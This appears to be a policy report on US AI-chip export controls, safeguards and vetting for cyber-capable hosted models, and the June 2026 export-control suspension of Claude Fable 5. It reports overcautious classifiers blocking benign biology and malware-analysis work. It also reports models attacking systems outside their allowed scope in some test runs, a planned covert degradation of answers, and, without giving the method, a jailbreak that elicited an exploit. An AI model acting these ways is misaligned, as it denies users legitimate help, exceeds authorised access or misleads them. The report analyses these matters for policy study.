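Between December 2025 and May 2026, the Commerce Department approved the shipment of 879,000 of the 3.4 million advanced chips that Chinese companies had requested. The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for BYD. All four are on a Pentagon list of companies with alleged links to the Chinese military. The public learned the figures only because the chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee used his legal powers to release them.

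If all the approved chips were H200s, they would have more computing power than all the chips smuggled by the end of 2025, by Epoch's median estimate. But a licence only permits shipment, and it was unclear how many of the chips ever left for China. Nvidia says it has stopped shipping H200s there despite holding some licences. The approvals show what the US government was willing to allow, but they should not be counted as part of China's stock of chips.

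If lawful sales on this scale went ahead, better enforcement against smugglers would do less to limit China's total computing power. It would still keep out Blackwell chips, which no licence covers and which made up much of the smuggling in 2025, and it would leave the government with some knowledge of who had the other chips.

### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could often rent one in another country. The rule of October 2023 required a licence for chips shipped "for an entity" with its headquarters in China, but it did not expressly mention a data centre in Malaysia that owned its chips and sold a Chinese customer time on them. BIS had also advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its rules, because the provider shipped nothing to the user. The result, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026),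 was that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of AI chips as sales to China fell.

ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips abroad supplied about a fifth of China's AI computing power in November 2026, and about a third of what Chinese companies could use to train the most advanced models. The second share is larger because rented chips tend to sit in larger clusters than Chinese-made ones. In April ChinaTalk had put the overall share at more than a third. The drop comes from a new model of China's supply, so it reflects the uncertainty of such estimates more than any change in renting. Epoch's smuggling figures exclude these chips because they never entered China.

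BIS tried to close part of the gap earlier in 2026. According to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*, the Commerce Department issued guidance saying it would enforce the licence requirement for Chinese companies' operations outside China. But data centres could keep using the chips they already had.

The interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 covers rented computing power. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere abroad if it knows that the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to a company from China or another restricted country. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 such countries, plus Macau. The limit also applies to separate sites that work together as a single system, and to customers from elsewhere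 that train models for a company from a restricted country.

The supplier has to ask how the data centre checks its customers and their ultimate owners. If the data centre cannot or will not answer, BIS will presume that the supplier knew about the forbidden use. This is a sensible way to deal with a shortage of inspectors, since it gives suppliers a reason to find out who will use their chips. It works less well when a customer has hidden its ownership from the data centre.

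The rule also applies to chips already installed. A data centre that later starts renting to a restricted company above the limit must get permission for the change (The National Law Review, 2026). Those already doing so have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. Systems used only to recommend products or content are exempt if the supplier reports them, but the exemption excludes anything that generates text, images or software.

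BIS added a separate licence requirement for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments monthly. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that Singapore and Malaysia are investigating whether chips or servers that passed through Malaysia went on to other countries. Malaysia will also make its data centres disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That could help a great deal, because Malaysian officials can visit a site more easily than American officials can.

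The legal basis is open to challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it assumed it needed new powers to regulate rentals. The House passed the bill, but it had not become law when BIS issued the rule. BIS now maintains that the 2023 wording already covered some rentals, including any in which a restricted company uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that BIS told companies that had read the wording more narrowly to report themselves. Those companies could reasonably reply that they had followed the agency's advice.

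### What 12 million TPP allows

The H100 has a TPP of 15,800, so a limit of 12 million TPP would allow about 760 of them, which press reports round to 750. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* cites a 2025 White House estimate that 26.9 million TPP equals roughly 1,700 advanced chips, which supports this figure because it gives about the same TPP per chip. The limit would allow only about 330 of Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip with a TPP of about 36,000.

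How much training can 750 H100s do? Each has a peak speed of nearly 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Suppose that each manages 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, about 40% of the peak. A training run of 10^25 operations, the size at which the European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk, would then take

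10^25 ÷ (750 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 3.3 × 10^7 seconds,

or about 386 days. A run ten times as large would take more than ten years. Set against the 10,000 to 100,000 chips that Barnett gives for training a frontier model, a cluster just under the limit is far too small to compete.

It is also large enough for many other tasks. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2.8 million hours of chip time on the H800, the version of the H100 with slower connections. A cluster of 750 chips could supply that in about five months. Better training methods will shorten these times, but the limit will stay at 12 million unless BIS changes it. At the slowest rate of improvement mentioned earlier, a factor of three a year, a result that takes 386 days with today's methods would take about 129 days with next year's.

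The limit restricts the use of finished models even less, since a few chips can run one. It can slow a Chinese company that wants to build a frontier model, but not a company that already has a dangerous model's weights.

A company could also rent a smaller amount from each of several unconnected providers, none of which would see what it rents elsewhere. Training one large model across such sites is difficult because the chips must exchange data constantly, though researchers are working on methods that need less data exchange. Running models, or using them to produce training data for other models, is easy to split among sites. Ansari observes that checking customers is straightforward for a single provider, but coordinating several providers is difficult.

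According to ChinaTalk, the rule has another gap because it covers only data centres outside the United States. It would not apply to a Chinese company renting computing power in Virginia, though ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify this. BIS has also published no list of factors for deciding licence applications from data centres above the limit, so the rule could be nearly a ban or little more than a formality.

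### Checking where a chip is

Location verification would let a chip's maker or a government check roughly where the chip is without sending an inspector. A trusted server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back, and the server times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a maximum distance:

distance ≤ (speed of light × delay) ÷ 2

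A server in Singapore should get a reply from a chip in southern Malaysia within a few milliseconds. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres away, so a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds. A smuggler can make the chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but can't make the reply arrive sooner than light could. Using several servers can narrow the area further. The method can distinguish Malaysia from most of China, but it can't identify a building and is unreliable near a border.

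The parts of this system largely exist. Nvidia's recent data-centre chips can already sign messages with a built-in key, and in 2025 the company built software, optional for customers, that estimates a chip's location from such delays. Nobody has shown in public that the system works against an owner who controls the building and wants to deceive it. The secret key would be the main target, since anyone who extracted it could answer from another place. Older chips may lack suitable hardware. Location checks are still much closer to use than meters that would count a chip's calculations. Ansari cites an estimate that such meters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take four more years before enough chips had them.

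The Chip Security Act would require controlled chips to have location verification before export, starting within 180 days of the law's passage. Exporters would also have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had moved somewhere it should not be. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the bill in May 2025, and members of the House introduced a matching one. In November 2026, senators were still considering chip tracking among other proposals, according to The Korea Times.

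Nvidia has objected that compulsory controls in hardware would create weaknesses that hackers could exploit and damage foreign customers' trust in American technology. The concern about trust has some support, because in July 2025 China's internet regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking when it summoned the company to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip. The concern about hacking is more persuasive against a remote off switch, which Nvidia has also opposed, than against a signed reply to a timing request. A poorly designed feature could still expose information about a customer's network, so independent security testing would have to come before any mandate.

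Location checks would have been useful in the Megaspeed case. Investigators could have checked the 50,000 missing chips and cleared any that responded from Malaysia. A chip that didn't respond might be in China, but it might also be broken or in a box. The check would do nothing about rentals, because a chip in Malaysia sends the same response whoever is using it.

### Whether the controls slow China

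Chinese companies' continuing demand for American chips is the best evidence that the controls hurt them. The companies asked to buy 3.4 million American chips in six months, which would make little sense if Chinese chips were as good and as plentiful. ChinaTalk cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, which suggests that four Chinese developers trained six leading models on Blackwell chips, which they could only have rented or smuggled. The finding shows that the controls have large gaps, but also that the best Chinese developers still go to considerable trouble to avoid relying on domestic hardware.

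Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* gives two reasons. American controls on chipmaking equipment make it more expensive for China to produce chips in the numbers that frontier models need, and the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented. ChinaTalk calculates that closing the gap in controls on rented computing power would add about six months to the American lead. That figure assumes effective enforcement, which ChinaTalk doubts, and comes from a model whose estimate of rented computing power changed a lot between April and November.

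The opposing argument is that the controls create a market for substitutes, as the limits on encryption did. A Chinese company that cannot buy Nvidia's best chips puts its money and engineers into improving domestic ones. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecasts that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, will raise its advanced capacity from 45,000 silicon wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, figures SemiAnalysis calls conservative. In memory, which the United States has restricted since December 2024, the Chinese manufacturer CXMT is planning a sixth large factory and wants 30% of the world market for DRAM, the standard type of memory chip, by 2030, according to Tom's Hardware.

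These figures don't show that export controls caused the growth. The Chinese government was spending heavily on a domestic chip industry years before October 2022. It also restricted imports of the H20 after Washington had allowed them again, which suggests that it would protect its chipmakers from Nvidia even if the United States dropped its controls. Some of the growth would have happened without the controls, and nobody has a good estimate of how much.

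Chip controls can slow Chinese AI companies and also push China to build its own chip industry, because the two effects work on different timescales. A company that cannot get enough chips this year trains a smaller model, while a new factory takes several years to build and longer to run well. Controls on chipmaking equipment matter more in the long run because they slow the growth of China's own industry. Selling China advanced chips while withholding the machines to make them could weaken its incentive to build that industry, which is the best argument for the H200 licences. But this also loosens the immediate restriction, and Beijing can defeat the strategy by refusing the chips.

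## Filtering hosted models and vetting their users

Chip controls can slow the development of new models, but they don't affect what people do with a model that is already hosted. Its developer has to decide which requests the model will answer, and for whom.

A hospital's software team might ask Claude Fable 5 to find the flaws in its patient-records system and prove that one is real by writing an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to break in. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public in June 2026. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), it is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gives only to selected partners. Only the public version's safeguards, which differ from those of Mythos 5, prevent an attacker with an account from using its hacking skills.

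### From request to answer

Developers train the models themselves to refuse dangerous requests. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 1.5% of advanced hacking requests with all safeguards on. It complied with 2.0% when OpenAI removed the outer filters, as it does for some vetted users, so the model's own training was enough to stop nearly all of these requests.

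Classifiers add a separate check on both the request and the answer. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes them as one layer among several, none of which is perfect alone. In a later post, Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories:

- Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, help attackers far more than defenders. The classifiers should block all of them.
- High-risk dual uses include writing exploits and penetration testing, in which a security team attacks a network with its owner's permission. The classifiers block these too, until Anthropic has a better way to identify legitimate users.
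- Low-risk dual uses include finding flaws that other models can already find. The classifiers allow many of these requests but still block a large fraction.
- Benign uses, such as debugging and installing patches, should get through, apart from occasional mistakes.

The hospital would probably get a list of simple flaws but not the exploit, even though security teams routinely write exploits. Anthropic says legitimate and harmful requests in the high-risk category differ in "who is doing the work, and under what authorization", and a classifier can't detect either.

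When a classifier blocked a request to Fable 5 at launch, the system passed it to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, instead of refusing, and told the user. For requests for help with building advanced AI models, Anthropic had planned to lower the quality of the answers without telling anyone. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that researchers objected so strongly that Anthropic dropped the secrecy the day after launch. An attacker can learn from a visible notice that a filter has reacted, but without one, honest users can't tell whether the model is bad at a task or has been instructed to do it badly.

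The developer can also review its records later to look for patterns across many requests. Anthropic has banned and reported accounts that used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Such reviews can stop an attacker from continuing, but they may come too late to prevent the first harmful answer. *Navigating Dual-Use*, by the AI security company Irregular, recommends combining review with a wider choice of responses. For example, a provider could allow a request but monitor the user, or allow it only after an identity check. A new user who immediately asks for advanced exploits would get more scrutiny than one with a long record of defensive work.

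### The safety margin

Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that it thinks are probably harmless. It calls these the safety margin. A request has to look clearly safe to get through, so the classifier is less likely to let a dangerous one pass. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It accepted that this would frustrate users, because the alternative was to withhold the model's other abilities from everyone.

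The margin was widest in biology, where Anthropic blocked almost all queries at launch. When a reporter from Understanding AI asked Fable 5 "What is protein?", the system switched to the weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a retrained classifier reduced these switches by about 85% in the company's own tests. Fable 5 can now help patients with lab results and clinicians with more of their work. But the system still switches models for questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic admitted in August that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

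A false alarm can do much more harm during an emergency. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. CBS News reports that Hugging Face's investigators tried to use advanced closed models, including Claude Opus and Fable, to reverse-engineer the attackers' tools. The safeguards misclassified the work as an attack and blocked it, so the investigators used open-weight models instead. Anthropic lists reverse engineering of malware as a benign use that its classifiers should allow, so blocking it was an error by the company's own standard.

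### Scoring a jailbreak

The size of the margin also affects how much a jailbreak matters. A jailbreak that only reaches something inside the margin is unlikely to help an attacker, but one that unlocks a wide range of attacks is a serious problem for the developer. Anthropic thinks no model can be made completely resistant to jailbreaks, so it is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a shared severity scale that separates minor jailbreaks from dangerous ones, based on four criteria.

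| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can do the same thing | The answers greatly speed up even an expert's work |
| Breadth | The jailbreak works on one narrow task | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many attempts | It works almost immediately |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work | It is already public |

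The scores add up to a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak with no capability gain gets CJS-0 whatever its other scores. Reviewers can raise the final level, for instance if no fix is available soon, but they can't lower it.

Capability gain depends on what else is available at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell just before that would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every security scanner can detect the flaw.

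Comparing a jailbreak with existing tools makes sense, but if five companies' models all leak the same dangerous ability, each company can point to the other four and report no capability gain. The comparison is also open to dispute when the developer chooses it. Amazon researchers' report of a Fable 5 jailbreak led to the model's temporary suspension in June 2026. Anthropic then tested several weaker models and found that they could all reproduce the one exploit in the report. That is good evidence that the jailbreak was minor, but an outside tester's comparison would be more convincing.

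Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the reported method in more than 99% of cases but raises more false alarms in ordinary coding. The company says researchers at the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models, agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

### Why most blocked requests are harmless

An accurate filter will still block far more honest users than attackers if attackers are rare. Take an invented example of 1,000,000 security requests, of which 0.1%, or 1,000, are malicious. The filter catches 99% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 5% of the others:

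Malicious requests stopped = 1,000 × 0.99 = 990

Legitimate requests blocked = 999,000 × 0.05 = 49,950

Malicious share of all blocked requests = 990 ÷ (990 + 49,950) ≈ 1.9%

Ten malicious requests get through, and about 98% of the blocked requests are legitimate. Catching those ten as well would still leave the malicious share of blocked requests at about 2%. Reducing the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% helps much more, because the number of legitimate requests blocked falls to 4,995 and the malicious share rises to about 17%.

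A wider safety margin catches more malicious requests but also blocks more legitimate ones. Suppose a filter screens a million requests, 1,000 of them malicious, and a wider margin raises its catch rate from 99% to 99.5% but doubles its false-alarm rate to 10%. The filter stops five more malicious requests and blocks another 49,950 legitimate ones, or about 10,000 for each extra malicious request. This could be worthwhile if a block only means a slightly worse answer from a weaker model and the malicious request would have shut down a hospital. It is much harder to justify if the attacker can get the same help elsewhere.

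Letting users skip the filter once they pass an identity check reduces the number of legitimate requests blocked, but it can also help attackers. Suppose 60% of the legitimate requests come from users who pass the check. The filter would then block only 19,980 legitimate requests. But if attackers with stolen or misleading credentials also pass, and send 2% of the malicious requests, those 20 requests get through. The filter misses about ten others, so the total rises from 10 to about 30. A provider therefore has good reason to keep monitoring vetted users and to block the most destructive requests from everyone.

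### Project Glasswing

Anthropic began vetting users on a large scale with Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. The company gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release publicly, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in June that about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries would join, including suppliers to the power, water and healthcare sectors. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Anthropic estimated that, for most of the new partners, a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people.

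Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, claims that the partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in the first month. Outsiders can check only some of this total, which is the company's own. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing the model, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

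Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code is public and often maintained by volunteers. The model reported 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, examined 1,752 of those 6,202. They confirmed that 1,587 (91%) were real flaws, but agreed that only 1,094 (62%) were high or critical.

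Fixing the flaws took far longer than finding them. By 22 May, Anthropic had told maintainers about an estimated 530 high- or critical-severity flaws, and they had patched 75. Across all severities, 1,596 flaws had been disclosed and 97 patched, according to Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. Much of this backlog was to be expected after a few weeks, since a serious flaw took two weeks on average to patch. But some maintainers were so overloaded that they asked Anthropic to slow down.

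Progress was still slow nearly five months after the launch. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared Anthropic's claims with its public ledger of disclosed flaws. Of 26,153 claimed findings, 2,736 had reached the ledger, which listed 202 as fixed and 245 as withdrawn. Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 as fixed. Among the ledger's flaws with severity ratings from both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that severe.

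Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, but his numbers come from Anthropic's published records. Those numbers understate the programme's total effect. Mozilla alone fixed more flaws than the entire ledger lists as fixed, so the ledger must leave out at least some of the work that partners did on their own code. The conflicting totals are still a good reason for outside auditing. The security expert Bruce Schneier went further in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, published on Schneier on Security. He rejected the common view that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws, and criticised Anthropic for asking people to trust it without giving details.

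### OpenAI's Daybreak tiers

OpenAI's vetting programme, Daybreak, has had two levels since August 2026. Daybreak Blue gives approved users the company's general models with fewer filters, for work such as reviewing code and investigating break-ins. Daybreak Red gives them models trained specifically to find flaws and write exploits. Individuals and organisations can apply. OpenAI checks their identity, monitors their use and requires them to attest that their work is lawful. Since 1 September, individual users have also had to log in with a hardware security key, a physical device that makes an account harder to steal.

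The levels differ greatly for advanced work. GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 2.0% of requests under Daybreak Blue, while the specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber complied with 95.0% on the same test. A user who passes the Blue checks may therefore still find that the model won't help with an authorised attack on a client's system. An earlier specialised model complied with 57.3% of requests, and security researchers had complained that it kept refusing them.

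OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November 2026 and gave it the company's highest cybersecurity risk rating, "Critical". The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating* reports that selected Daybreak Red customers received it first and that all approved Red customers would get it over the coming weeks. Its early users included Mozilla, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco.

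OpenAI says its researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox. Mozilla rated them high severity, so that result doesn't depend on OpenAI's judgement alone. The model also produced working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most of the world's servers, including 588 that were previously unknown. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* cautions that independent verification is limited.

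Reports conflict on whether all the flaws had been patched. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), citing CyberScoop, says the owners had already patched them all. But ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) says OpenAI had sent maintainers 304 critical Linux findings with proposed patches, and other fixes were still in progress. The Indian Express adds that Mozilla had only begun releasing its fixes. It is more likely that the repairs were unfinished, given how slowly maintainers worked through the Glasswing findings.

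Vetting a user doesn't guarantee that the model will do only what the user has permission to do. OpenAI therefore tested whether the model attacked systems outside the limits it was given. Without extra safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber did so in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. Even the lower rate matters for a tool that thousands of people may leave running for hours.

### Who is left out

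Glasswing chooses organisations whose software many others depend on, so a small hospital benefits mainly when its suppliers fix their products. OpenAI has tried to reach smaller organisations indirectly. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) describes a programme that lets vetted security companies use its models to protect their customers. OpenAI has since announced $1 billion to subsidise access for government agencies and essential services with limited resources. A small business that provides no essential service and can't afford a security company would benefit little from either measure.

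Foreign defenders depend on American companies, and sometimes on the American government, for access to models. After the June suspension, Anthropic restored access to Mythos 5 for a group of US organisations while it was still negotiating access for other American and foreign partners.

Independent researchers can apply to Daybreak, but approval for Blue gives them much less than approval for Red would. The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, reports that some researchers complain Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models without safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) also reports that many defenders have faced high refusal rates from leading models.

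### Matching credentials to knowledge

Admitting users to whole tiers is a crude way to control what they may ask. In *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, Wybitul (2025) proposes requiring a credential for each category of sensitive knowledge. In biology, basic facts would be open to everyone. A user who wanted a gene-editing protocol would have to prove their identity, which existing services can check for less than $2. Someone asking which features of a virus human antibodies recognise would need a biosafety certificate. The system would classify each answer, check the user's credentials and either release the answer or explain which credential is missing.

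Offering a credential check for questions that a model already refuses can only help honest users, who can ignore the offer or complete the check. Wybitul argues that this need not reduce safety if the checks are strict enough. Requiring credentials for questions that models now answer freely is a harder choice, because it adds work for legitimate users. He supports it in fields such as pathogen biology, where ordinary-looking questions can add up to dangerous knowledge. He estimates that requiring a check for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of all queries. The burden would be uneven, however, since a virologist might face a check on almost every question and an accountant on none.

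The system also needs a reliable way to recognise restricted knowledge. Giving each group of users a separate model would be secure, because each model would lack the knowledge its users weren't authorised to access, but a company might have to maintain dozens of models. Classifiers are easier to add but can still make the mistakes they make now. Wybitul's most original suggestion is to confine each category of knowledge to its own part of the model, which would run only for authorised users. An attacker who stopped that part from running to avoid detection would also lose the knowledge in it. Nobody has tested this method for access control.

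Verifying users has several unsolved problems. Some countries don't issue the certificates providers would require, which would exclude competent researchers there. Wybitul suggests manual approval in the meantime, but that needs staff who can judge unfamiliar institutions. Linking real names to sensitive questions also creates records that a government could demand or a thief could steal. Even simple facts about a user can be hard to check. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 for everyone in June partly because it couldn't reliably verify nationality in real time.

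A genuine credential doesn't prove good intentions either. The FBI concluded that a scientist at an Army biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001. He died before any trial, but someone in his position would have passed almost any check of identity or training. Credential checks are better at keeping out people with no plausible reason to ask than at stopping a trusted expert.

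### Is the head start worth it?

Vetting gives defenders time to fix flaws before attackers have a model that can find them. In June 2026 Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and warned that some might release them without safeguards.

The head start may have been shorter than that. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, argues that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 has reached the same level of cyber capability. He says its weights had been public for over a month when he first made this argument, a few weeks before the end of October. That puts the release around the start of September, roughly five months after Glasswing began. Lambert says he is not a cybersecurity expert, so the comparison needs better support.

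He also claimed that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview's weights had become public in April. If he was right, the head start would be much less valuable. He became less confident after a wave of serious software flaws came to light in October, but he still expected an expensive period of repairs rather than a collapse of public infrastructure.

Five months was enough time for Mozilla, which had engineers ready to fix its own code, but far too little for most of the open-source findings. At the average rate of those first five months, Anthropic would need another three and a half years to add the remaining findings to its ledger. Many of them are minor or mistaken, and the rate may improve, but a longer head start would achieve little without more people to check and repair the code. Funding maintainers would probably improve security more than admitting another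 large company to Glasswing.

The critics are also right to object to companies choosing who gets access. Anthropic and OpenAI write the criteria, decide who meets them and publish most of the evidence that their programmes work. This was easier to defend in April, when Anthropic had to choose quickly and knew more about its model than anyone else. But the company now says that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need access to the most advanced tools, and it admitted only about 200 in its first two rounds. It will have to make many more close decisions about small firms and foreign researchers, and applicants can't contest a refusal without knowing the criteria behind it.

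## Withdrawing a model by government order

A government can overrule a developer's decision about who may use a model. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department overruled Anthropic by placing export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 three days after their release. The controls lasted 18 days. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes them as the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

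### Voluntary testing

On 2 June, ten days before the controls began, President Trump signed an executive order that made government testing of new models voluntary. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) describes it as a scaled-back version of a draft that Trump rejected in May, hours before he was due to sign it. His former AI adviser David Sacks had reportedly raised concerns.

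According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, the order gave the Treasury and two security agencies 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring models' hacking abilities. They also had to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers could then choose to give officials access up to 30 days before a release and work with them to pick "trusted partners" for early use. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* points out that the order expressly disclaimed any power to require a licence or permit for an AI model.

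The agencies had worked on this framework for only a week when Anthropic released its models on 9 June. But Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that US officials, AISI and private testers had already joined the company's staff in attacking Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch.

### From release to restoration

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, found a way around those safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Their report reached the government.

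Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, at 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June. The letter's central sentence, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), required a licence to export the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It switched off both models for everyone that night but kept its older ones running.

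Company staff and officials then negotiated for two weeks. On 18 June two Republican and two Democratic members of the House sent Lutnick twelve questions about his evidence and about who would decide when to restore access. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a company that had built its product on Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, asked a federal court to cancel the order.

Lutnick partly relented on 26 June. A second letter let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, without a licence. The South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026) cites an unnamed source who put the number of organisations at more than 100. Fable 5 remained unavailable, even though it has much stronger safeguards than Mythos 5. Fable 5 would be open to the general public, which is harder to trust than a list of known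 companies defending their own networks.

The remaining controls ended on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

### How a letter can impose a licence requirement

An export control normally begins with a published rule that lists the items it covers. Commerce instead sent an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for certain exports and takes effect immediately. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce had regularly sent such letters to American sellers of chips and chipmaking equipment, usually to stop sales to particular customers, but had never used one this broadly.

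The BIS regulation that Lutnick cited allows a letter when there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will serve military intelligence in China, Russia, Iran or several other countries. It sets no standard of proof and doesn't require BIS to show the company its evidence. The company can apply for a licence, but BIS starts with a presumption of refusal.

The company has little chance of overturning the decision in court. Congress exempted export controls from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, as the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* (2024) shows. That act normally requires agencies to consult the public before issuing a rule and lets courts strike down arbitrary decisions. A company can still argue that BIS exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution, but these claims are harder to win. In 1991 the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that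 studies how agencies work, recommended that Congress repeal the same exemption in an older export law, but Congress included it in the 2018 law.

The letter didn't need wide agreement inside the government either. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that other departments had not formally reviewed it and did not have to, according to S&P Global (2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments do review ordinary licence applications, so Commerce needed less consultation to withdraw a model worldwide than to decide on a single chip shipment.

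The regulation was also a poor fit for what Lutnick wanted. It concerns military intelligence in a short list of countries, which doesn't explain a ban on users in Britain or Canada. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter did not identify any military-intelligence use the models made possible. The regulation defines such a use mainly as building, operating or repairing military equipment. Lutnick also relied on a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology. In Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), the four House members asked whether his department had followed that law's interagency and public notice process.

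### Why a ban on foreigners shut out Americans

Under US export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. Lutnick's letter therefore covered a French student in Boston as well as a user in Paris, and only US citizens and permanent residents were exempt.

Anthropic didn't know its users' nationalities. Even with more time, it would have struggled to find out, because many people reach its models through another company's software. Greenberg Traurig warned businesses that they might have to check every employee and contractor whose tools could send requests to the models. A company that broke the rules could face criminal penalties. With 90 minutes to act, Anthropic could be sure of complying only by switching the models off for everyone.

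The ban also applied to the company's own foreign employees. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out that such a control could lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. Lutnick exempted these employees two weeks later.

It is doubtful that using a hosted model counts as receiving an export, because the user gets an answer but never receives the weights. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three BIS opinions, issued between 2009 and 2014, that treated remote use of software as outside the rules if the user received no technology or source code. The Remote Access Security Act would extend export controls to remote access, which also suggests that existing rules do not cover it, but the Act had still not become law.

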